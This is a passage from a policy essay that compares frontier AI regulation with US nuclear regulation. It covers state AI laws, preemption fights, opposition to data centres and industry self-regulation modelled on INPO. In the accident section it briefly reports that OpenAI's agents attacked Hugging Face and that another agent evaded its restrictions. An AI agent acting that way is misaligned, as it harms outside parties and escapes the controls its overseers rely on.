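| An accident causes a crackdown | After the July 2026 incident, companies paused some work and signed a voluntary accord | Wrong so far, but the accident was small |

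### How strict rules became weaker

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

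New York's RAISE Act also became milder. The version legislators passed would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Colorado went further and replaced a law it had already enacted. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

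The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, though the same legislation added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. Such postponements should be rare if regulation works like a ratchet, with rules that tighten but seldom loosen.

These reversals happened mostly because the industry and the White House fought the rules. In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to introduce it again. The nuclear industry of the 1970s also had powerful allies in Washington, but a federal regulator already controlled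 its licences.

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI rules than on writing its own. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against the proposal.

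States have passed AI laws despite this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group lobbies against such laws, and its count doesn't show how many of them affect frontier models. In 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The total number of AI rules is therefore growing even though the strictest proposals keep failing. This resembles the early stage of reactor regulation in that nobody planned the total burden.

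### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also won full control of six more state governments. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and inform Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

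The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It originally barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones. She also wants to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

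A federal floor would work like a ratchet, because states could make rules stricter than the national standard but never looser. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thinks Congress should build on the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who runs the industry group that counted the state bills, wants a single national standard instead (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler, Schruers and Fiefia all agreed that AI needs more oversight.

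Most of these proposals would still let a company release a model without asking permission. But a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would let the government halt the deployment of models that carry catastrophic risks. If Congress adopted it, the nuclear comparison would become much more relevant, since the NRC's power over the industry came from its ability to withhold permission.

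### Do the rules favour large companies?

The main frontier AI proposals exempt small companies, although critics of regulation often warn that it protects established companies from competition. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Utah's bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies that earn at least $500 million a year. Schruers, one of the critics, said that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and might drive some services out of certain states.

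But a fixed threshold of this kind would gradually cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Barnett's figures imply that 10²⁶ calculations cost about $100 million in 2023. If the price keeps halving every two to three years, the same amount will cost only $3 million to $10 million in 2033. A law intended for a handful of companies could then cover many more, without any legislator voting to extend it. Utah's revenue limit would prevent this. Legislators could also raise the threshold as prices fall, though the reactor rules give some reason to doubt that they would do so promptly.

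### What happened after an AI accident?

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the closest AI equivalent so far to Three Mile Island, and companies responded before any government did. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run at the end of August. In September, after another agent evaded its restrictions, OpenAI again halted much of the work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it had better safeguards.

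Barnett thought an open-ended condition like that would prolong a pause. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that it has. A government agency would have no such reasons, so the companies' own pauses are poor evidence about how long one required by law would last.

The White House responded with a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed on September 29. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. This was a far weaker reaction than the NRC's after Three Mile Island, partly because the damage was limited and partly because no American agency licenses frontier models. Reactors already needed licences, so the NRC could stop issuing them immediately. A government without such a power has to pass a law first, and the public may have lost interest by then.

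Barnett is sympathetic to licences for powerful AI systems and to compulsory liability insurance, though he stressed that his view would depend on the details. But licensing also made his third route possible for reactors, so a supporter of licences who accepts his forecast has to explain why AI licences would work differently.

### What makes AI different from reactors?

Software is much easier to move than a power plant, although a reactor can send electricity across a border. A company can copy a finished model to another country in minutes, and researchers can work remotely for a laboratory abroad. Belrose expected that a pause would create illegal laboratories that rented computers in countries that had not joined it, and that the least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories based in those countries.

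Heninger replies that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading. Most innovation in a field happens in one or a few cities, and if regulators crush such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. American law also reaches people abroad. Swiss police, for example, arrested officials of FIFA, the football federation, at America's request. Heninger's argument applies better to stopping the next generation of AI than to recalling a model that people have already downloaded.

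AI products also change within months, which affects regulation in two opposite ways. Much of the extra cost of American reactors came from rules that changed during construction, and a developer that trains a model in a few months is less likely to face that problem. But a delayed model may already be out of date when it is released, whereas a delayed reactor can still sell the same electricity, so a review that would only inconvenience a utility could ruin an AI company.

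Governments' fear of falling behind China may matter most. In a comment on Belrose's post, Gerald Monroe wrote that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel had all called AI strategically essential. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, immediately useful technology that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. But companies had a replacement for CFCs, and few governments expected cloning to help them win a war. No government in 1975 thought that a rival's cheaper reactors would threaten its survival, so this fear could keep AI regulation from only ever tightening, as nuclear regulation did.

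Competitive pressure has already influenced the debate in Europe. *Radical Optionality* quotes an appeal to the EU to "profoundly refocus" on closing its innovation gap with America and China. This pressure also makes it less likely that rules will spread abroad as the nuclear precedent predicts, because a country that regulates early will worry about losing business to one that doesn't.

In other respects AI is easier to regulate than most software. Several stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies for the most advanced work. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of expensive hardware, and a large data centre would be hard to hide from inspectors. The American government already decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers, although its aim is to compete with China, not to make AI safer.

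Those controls also show the limits of this approach. Lau and colleagues report allegations that a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, helped to supply restricted chips to China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close another loophole, which had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials can track hardware well enough to make evasion expensive, but they have to keep adding rules as people find ways around them, which is a common way for a ratchet to start.

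Public support for a slowdown could also last longer than political support for the industry. More than a thousand people asked for a six-month halt in March 2023. Nobody paused, but the debate made the public more uneasy about AI, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Three years later the industry had enough money and influence to weaken several laws, but not to win the vote in the Senate or keep AI from becoming an election issue.

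### How long does it take to reverse a ratchet?

The NRC's recent history shows that governments can loosen strict rules, but that this may take decades. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which let a utility apply once for permission to both build and run a reactor. It issued the first one in 2012, to the Vogtle project, whose two new reactors came into service only in 2023 and 2024.

Broader reform took until 2024, 45 years after Three Mile Island, when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to add to its mission statement that its licensing should be efficient and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The change in mission addressed the complaint that the agency was responsible only for preventing accidents.

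In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider ALARA, the 1971 rule on minimising radiation doses. Critics had attacked that rule for decades, but it lasted more than half a century before a president ordered such a review.

The reforms can't quickly restore the skills the industry lost. People who credit careful licensing for the industry's good safety record also fear that regulators will now miss something. Loosening a rule is harder than not adopting it, because officials have to show that the rule was unnecessary, not just expensive.

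Other rules have been just as durable. According to *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, an issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, reformers are still "only nibbling" at the edges of the National Environmental Policy Act half a century after Congress passed it. The issue presents the internet, which Washington largely left alone in the 1990s, as a better model.

Governments have reversed AI rules much faster than reactor rules. President Biden's executive order lasted about 15 months, and Colorado replaced its law after two years. But these rules had not created a large agency or an industry of lawyers and consultants dependent on them, and few companies had spent years learning to comply. The reactor rules became hard to remove only after they had been in force for some time. If Congress creates a licensing agency for AI, the slow reform of the NRC will be a better guide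 than these reversals to how easily a later government could undo it.

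## Is the opposition to data centres the anti-nuclear movement over again?

American towns can block the data centres that would run frontier models, and many did in 2026, although no US agency can refuse to license the models themselves. Local campaigns against data centres resemble the old fights over reactors, with crowded hearings, lawsuits and a large industrial site that residents don't want nearby. But most campaigners worry about water, electricity and land, and few seem to be motivated mainly by fear of an AI catastrophe. If these campaigns do great harm, AI safety advocates will deserve only a small part of the blame.

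### How much has the opposition stopped?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the next three months it affected another 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). These totals include projects that were only delayed, so they overstate what the opposition has prevented.

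*We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner column, claims that half of the data centres planned for 2026 have already been delayed or cancelled. The figure probably comes from a February forecast by Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's 140 planned projects to run into trouble, and blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026). "Half" was therefore the top of a forecast range, and most of those projects were delayed rather than cancelled.

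On July 14 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to one year. Legislators in 14 other states had considered bans or delays by then, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to S&P Global. The Republican governor of Texas announced a moratorium in August. In Congress, the moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would apply to new construction above 20 megawatts. That limit would exempt many ordinary data centres but not the largest AI sites, such as the one in Louisiana for which Meta has arranged 7,000 megawatts.

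In March, more Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area (71 percent) than a nuclear plant (53 percent), according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a nearby nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking about it in 2001. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in another poll, in June, only 27 percent of voters would support a data centre nearby, the lowest figure for any project tested.

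When voters then had a chance to act on these views, they went against data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums in 2026 up to November 13 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On November 3, the day of the midterm elections, the count was 40 of 41. Both counts come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. The Telegraph, quoted in nuclear-news' *America's AI backlash will change the world* (2026), wrongly reported the total for the year as the total for the week of the midterms. The table groups the results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

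| What voters did on November 3 | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning or similar step in favour of a project | 6 |
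| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 |

Only 20 of the 41 votes banned or paused anything, so Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) is wrong to claim that voters everywhere but one town either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. That one town was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against a new review process. The vote didn't affect the large data centre the town had already approved, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026).

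The industry won again on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Ballotpedia lists this as two measures, which brings the year's count to 46 of 49.

These towns are not a fair sample of the country. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which residents' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where people were already angry.

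### The comparison with Seabrook

The Washington Examiner column is by Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to President Trump. He compares the campaigns against data centres to the Clamshell Alliance, which activists formed in the mid-1970s to fight the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. In 1977 the Alliance demanded an immediate and permanent halt to building and exporting nuclear plants. Pfeiffer thinks it lost at Seabrook, which now supplies nearly 8 percent of New England's electricity, but won nationally, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors and the suppliers and skilled workers dispersed. He expects "temporary" moratoriums on data centres to end the same way.

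His own dates don't fit this story well. He writes that utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 and placed their last order by 1978, so orders had collapsed before the Alliance became famous by occupying the Seabrook site in May 1977. The Alliance also didn't fail completely at Seabrook, where the owners finished only one of the two planned reactors. It opened in 1990, two years after the main owner went bankrupt, though the protests were only one of the project's troubles.

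Opposition to data centres is also much broader than opposition to reactors was. In 1976 voters rejected anti-nuclear measures in all seven states that had them on the ballot. Data centres lose almost every local vote, and in Gallup's survey majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all opposed having one nearby. Mother Jones traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Conservative activists have also organised protests. But no state has held a statewide vote on data centres. Campaigners in Ohio tried to force one but did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed. Some people who vote against a site in their own town might well accept one elsewhere.

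Opponents of reactors mainly feared a rare accident, whereas opponents of data centres mostly object to the water, electricity and land the buildings use in normal operation, and to the noise they make.

The two movements also have different legal powers. Campaigners against reactors could fight in federal licensing hearings, whereas a data centre usually depends on local decisions about land. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that residents typically discover a project late, pack the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium. If officials refuse, residents turn to lawsuits, recall elections or ballot measures. A town therefore has more control over its own land than Seabrook's neighbours had, but much less influence over the industry, because an Ohio city's ban applies only in that city, while one new federal rule could force changes at dozens of reactors.

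The opposition has had mixed results so far. In July a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre project near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges. In Utah, a county approved the enormous Stratos project although more than 3,700 people had filed protests over its water rights. Technology companies still expected to invest $745 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Pfeiffer's fear that Americans will forget how to build is premature, because data centre builders have plenty of work.

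The comparison is weakest on what happens after a project is cancelled. When a utility cancelled a reactor it needed, it burned coal instead. A data centre consumes electricity, and many developers now build gas plants to supply it. Stratos would run on gas. Stopping such a project means less fuel is burned, unless the company builds it elsewhere. Any serious harm would have to come from the loss of computing power.

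Zweifel-Keegan suggests that a better precedent is the fight by Minnesota farmers against high-voltage power lines in the 1970s. The lines crossed their land to supply other people, which a book on the dispute calls the "sacrificial lamb problem". When hearings and lawsuits failed, some farmers shot out thousands of insulators and toppled towers, and delayed the lines for years. Opponents of data centres have mostly been peaceful, but their complaint is similar. They bear the burdens of something that mainly benefits others, and they feel that nobody asked them.

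### Why do people object?

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution or noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. Only some of these can have come from people who fear a catastrophe, since others dislike AI for different reasons.

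Kristin Wade helped gather signatures for a referendum, due in January 2027, that would ban data centres throughout Coweta County, Georgia. She doesn't object to AI, and she works in technology and considers data centres necessary, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. She is angry that officials rezoned rural conservation land for one, and would prefer them in areas already set aside for industry.

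Opponents may still have deeper reasons than the ones they state. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centres have become a proxy for anxiety about AI because they are the most visible part of it. An editorial from The Economist, carried by Mint, similarly attributes the hostility to AI's bad reputation, after AI bosses spent years warning about lost jobs and extinction. This would help explain why people prefer a reactor to a data centre, even though a reactor can have a far worse accident. But much of the anxiety is probably about work. In a Pew survey, adults under 30 had become more negative about AI mainly because they feared it would take jobs.

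Distrust makes all of these complaints worse. One data centre used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours. The Economist considers worries about water "confected", because modern data centres use far less in total than America's golf courses, and it doubts that AI has raised electricity bills. It may be right about the national totals, but they will do little to reassure a household whose taps barely run. A company that hid its water use will also have trouble persuading anyone that its other figures are honest.

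### Who is behind the campaigns?

Some AI safety advocates have helped the opposition to data centres. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a conservative group that called a national day of protest for July 18, says AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet". Jordan Schachtel, a writer who supports AI, reported that a few effective altruists concerned with AI safety had fostered the group to reach conservatives and then handed it over to conservatives. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* accepts this account but calls the effort coalition-building, not deceit. Stop the AI Race also joined environmental campaigners in the October walkout.

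Safety advocates who think the complaints about water are exaggerated can hardly repeat them in good conscience, and doing so would justify Andrew Ng's criticism of opportunistic messages.

These alliances are small compared with the local movement. Data Center Watch estimates that there are 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Residents would have had reasons to object even without safety advocates. Safety advocates are more responsible for the bills and protests they support, and perhaps for some of the general unease about AI.

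Some Republicans blame China for the opposition. The leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the Trump administration to investigate whether China secretly funds it, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that "foreign-sourced dark money" was coming in. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You hate data centers*, an angry column in defence of the protesters, calls the claim unsubstantiated and notes that some of the committee's evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank.

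The evidence of local support for the opposition is much stronger than the evidence of foreign influence. Officials in Coweta County, for example, verified the signatures of 11,065 registered voters. A request for an investigation is not evidence of foreign funding, and although foreign accounts do post about American data centres, very few of the fake accounts that X uncovered were meant to slow American AI. A foreign government could have paid for some advertisements or encouraged some groups without anyone knowing, but it can't have produced majorities in dozens of towns.

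### Do broad movements stop the wrong thing?

Critics of PauseAI sometimes argue that a broad movement stops whatever is easiest to stop, which may not be what is dangerous. Nearly everyone would welcome a ban on nuclear weapons that bound every country, but agreeing on one was very hard because any particular version might weaken one side without removing the danger. To stop a reactor, campaigners needed to win over only a few officials or a nervous utility. In this account, they ended up blocking the reactors, which were useful, and leaving the weapons in place.

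Some people reply that the world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as at the 1986 peak. If campaigners contributed to the reduction, they may have done more good than harm. But the collapse of the Soviet Union probably contributed far more, as those who make this argument admit. Their opponents answer that a small contribution to disarmament can't make up for the extra global warming.

That answer is too quick, because even a small reduction in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh the harm from building fewer reactors. If campaigners caused a quarter of the American shortfall in reactors, they caused perhaps 8,000 to 85,000 deaths. Lowering the probability of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by 0.01 percentage points would save 100,000 lives on average. Nobody knows whether the campaigners lowered the risk even that much, and the credit would belong mainly to the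 separate campaign against nuclear weapons.

The objection is still useful as a warning about AI. Campaigners who want visible victories will be tempted to fight local data centres instead of pursuing a treaty on superintelligence, because a few thousand voters can keep a data centre out of their town, while a treaty would need the agreement of China and the United States.

### Would blocking data centres make AI safer?

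A local ban doesn't require companies to test or control their models, and it applies equally to careful and careless developers. It could reduce the danger only by limiting computing power, and a company that loses one site can usually look for another. In WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), a lobbyist for the industry in Ohio said he hoped the state would not "deter us and send us to other states". The bans are therefore likely to move many projects, possibly to places with weaker pollution rules.

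They will also raise costs. Existing and fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. That helps companies that already own a lot of capacity and hurts those that rent. But a modest increase wouldn't delay AI for long. If local opposition raised the price of computing by 20 percent, but that price otherwise kept halving every two to three years, it would return to its original level in about six to ten months.

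A shortage could matter more than the price. Axios describes how building data centres more slowly would limit the computing power companies need to improve their models. But companies use the same kind of data centre to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A company short of capacity could reserve computing power for its most advanced research and ration everything else. The public would then lose some of AI's benefits while the dangerous work continued.

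The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium would be harder to avoid, because developers couldn't just move to another state. It would probably slow American AI if it lasted for years, but companies could still build abroad and use their existing data centres, presumably with new chips. The Economist fears that such restrictions would give China the lead. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the moratorium would be worth that risk only if Chinese developers were behind by more time than it lasted, or if China slowed down too.

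The best argument for these campaigns is political. The bill would end the moratorium once Congress passed an AI law, which gives the industry a reason to accept such a law. The issue also helped candidates in November. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), though many other things affected that race. Politicians who owe their seats partly to anger at AI companies may be more willing to vote for safety rules.

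They may also be satisfied with much less. Shortly after the election, a group representing several developers published a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for their own power, use less water and choose sites that suit the community. Perry, a village in Ohio, voted to offer developers tax breaks if they gave financial guarantees. If companies keep such promises, many of today's opponents will have what they wanted. AI safety advocates would then lose many allies, and the models would be no safer.

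## How do safety advocates propose to avoid the nuclear outcome?

Many safety advocates accept that America regulated nuclear power badly but still want rules for AI. Some argue that accidents turned the public against reactors, so the best way to protect AI is to prevent a disaster. Others try to design rules that can't accumulate as the reactor rules did. But advocates who think AI could kill everyone often want licences or a complete halt, and worry much less about holding the technology back.

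### Did accidents ruin nuclear power?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the argument about accidents in March 2025, while President Trump's advisers were drafting a plan for AI. Its *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* warns that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could undermine public trust in AI and leave America behind its rivals. Someone who wants AI to develop quickly could accept the paper's whole argument. It opposes heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears, but it also opposes reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute, because a government that can't anticipate the risks is more likely to suffer such a disaster.

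CNAS cites polls showing that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, and that nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it.

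These figures are better evidence of timing than of cause. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before Three Mile Island, so comparing the years before and after 1979 overstates the accident's effect. Accidents also don't always stop a technology. Blandford and May, writing soon after Fukushima, noted that nuclear energy was still expanding worldwide.

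Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, made a similar argument against Marc Andreessen's manifesto at the end of 2023. Masnick calls himself a techno-optimist and agrees with much of what Andreessen says, but he writes in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* that Andreessen has the nuclear history backwards. In his account, companies deployed the first reactors without enough thought, and the excessive caution was a reaction to the disasters that followed. He thinks the world would have far more nuclear power if the early builders had avoided meltdowns, and that the same goes for AI.

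One of Masnick's readers objected that reactor costs began to soar around 1970, and blamed the National Environmental Policy Act and ALARA, the rule on minimising radiation doses, both of which are older than either accident. The dates support the reader, because the rules began tightening well before Three Mile Island. As a remedy, Masnick imagines early reactors built so carefully that the risk was "effectively zero", but an official with that goal can always ask for one more safeguard.

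A careful company can lose the public's confidence because of an accident at a careless one, even one in another country. More care in America, for example, would not have prevented the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor.

Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody, but confidence in nuclear power fell anyway, which is a harder problem for this argument. People were probably frightened because experts had lost control of something they had promised was safe. If so, AI companies would have to prevent frightening incidents as well as deadly ones, and they had already failed to do that by the summer of 2026.

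An essay that Gruber (2026) quotes with approval explains more convincingly why the accidents mattered so much. It argues that the nuclear industry had spent two decades not listening to the public, so people did not trust it in a crisis. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was a question "that we missed rather badly". On this view, AI is in a weaker position than nuclear power was. Most Americans favoured more reactors a few years before Three Mile Island, whereas far more Americans now dislike AI than like it.

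Some supporters of nuclear power are now making the same argument to their own government. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that the Trump administration is rapidly rewriting thousands of pages of reactor rules and that more than 400 people have left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since the president took office. Many longtime promoters of the industry fear that this recklessness will discredit responsible projects. They want more reactors but don't assume that weaker oversight is the way to get them.

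### How the nuclear industry policed itself

Utilities also concluded from Three Mile Island that an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all, so in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at every plant. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the Institute's self-regulation as a surprising success.

The Institute describes how it works in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The NRC checks whether plants obey federal rules. The Institute writes higher standards with the industry's help and sends a team to each plant about every two years to see how well the plant meets them. Many of the inspectors work at other plants. The industry expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, in addition to the Institute's permanent staff of about 305.

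Each plant receives a written report and an overall score. The reports are confidential so that workers will speak frankly about problems. Members also warn one another about equipment failures and near-accidents. Such a warning might have helped at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open in 1979. The operators did not know that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977.

The industry pays for this itself. The Institute has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from its 22 members, an average of about $5 million each. Every company licensed to build or run an American commercial reactor is a member, and dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has.

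The Institute can't revoke a licence, but it has several ways to put pressure on a company.

- **Embarrassment.** At an annual conference, chief executives attend a closed session that ranks the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer sees the reports, and the results affect what members pay.
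- **Escalation.** If managers don't respond, the Institute goes to the chief executive and then to the company's board.
- **Suspension.** As a last resort, the Institute can suspend a company's membership.

The NRC also backs up the Institute. If inspectors find that a plant has broken a federal rule and the company hasn't reported it, the Institute makes sure the NRC finds out.

### Did it work?

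American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010, and utility officials gave the Institute much of the credit, according to Claims Journal (2010). That increase gives a one-gigawatt reactor about 2.6 TWh more electricity a year. Across roughly 95 reactors of that size, the gain is about 250 TWh a year, as much as 30 extra reactors would produce. If that electricity replaced coal power at European death rates, it prevented about 7,000 deaths a year.

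How much of the time a nuclear plant runs is weak evidence of its safety, though the two may be connected. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages at American plants fell after Three Mile Island. But another study, published by the NRC, compared plants' operating hours and outage rates with five of the agency's safety indicators and found no relationship.

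The Institute also reports that radiation doses and accident rates among workers are close to record lows, but admits that emergency shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024. Nobody can say how much of the long-term improvement the Institute caused, because over the same period the NRC was tightening its own rules and experienced companies were buying badly run plants. James Ellis, a former head of the Institute, said in a presentation that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

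Utilities ran their old reactors very well for decades but started hardly any new ones, so the Institute may have saved the existing plants without reviving the industry. Safety may be necessary for public confidence but not enough to make companies build. This history is a disappointing precedent for anyone who promises AI companies that safety will lead to growth. It isn't decisive, because new reactors were also too expensive, whereas AI companies have plenty of customers.

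### Victor's proposal for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies create their own version of the Institute. Victor disclosed in the Los Angeles Times that he sits on the Institute's independent advisory board, which gives him a reason to favor it.

Victor distinguishes between regulation that helps companies learn about new risks, which is what the Institute does, and regulation that forbids and punishes. He fears that some companies, and apparently the Trump administration, dread the second kind so much that they will reject both. He plans to start with the few big companies working in the United States and expand later. Dario Amodei had just proposed evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Victor thought the proposal resembled the Institute's work but lacked the independence it needs.

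Staffing would be difficult. Utilities are willing to lend engineers to inspect each other's plants, but an AI company doesn't want a rival's employee learning how it trains its models. Victor expects that a separate body could hire enough top engineers who care about safety if it paid them well. He may be right, but engineers who have left the frontier companies will gradually know less about the newest systems.

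In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor acknowledged other limits. Some risks come from operating a technology and others from inventing it, and nuclear power mainly offers lessons about operation. A frontier model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. He said people should look to other industries for lessons about that risk, and mentioned genetic engineering as one that has faced it.

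Victor also said that nearly all successful self-regulation has happened because a government was ready to impose something worse. For example, the electricity industry set up a body to keep the grid reliable after a huge blackout in the north-east because it expected stricter government rules if it did nothing. He doubts that Washington currently poses such a threat to AI companies, though the new Congress may change that.

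AI companies also have weaker financial reasons to cooperate than nuclear utilities do. An emergency shutdown costs a utility money, so measures that make a reactor safer often make it more profitable too. In AI, a longer safety test delays a product and lets a competitor get ahead. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommends the nuclear model and calls the companies hostages of one another, but he observes that when one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear utilities never faced that pressure when another utility ran its reactor badly.

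The Institute hasn't kept newcomers out, which is one advantage of copying it. TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, joined in July 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). An AI body run by a few large companies could be less open to newcomers, because those companies would be inspecting their competitors.

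### Rules designed to avoid a ratchet

*Radical Optionality*, which Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock published on April 20, 2026, is the fullest attempt to design AI rules around the lesson of nuclear power. They accept that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, but point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They expect sufficiently powerful AI to have military uses that may be just as significant, so they think some regulation is coming and that a government that hasn't prepared will regulate badly.

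Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on getting ready. They propose all the measures in this table except expiry dates for safety rules.

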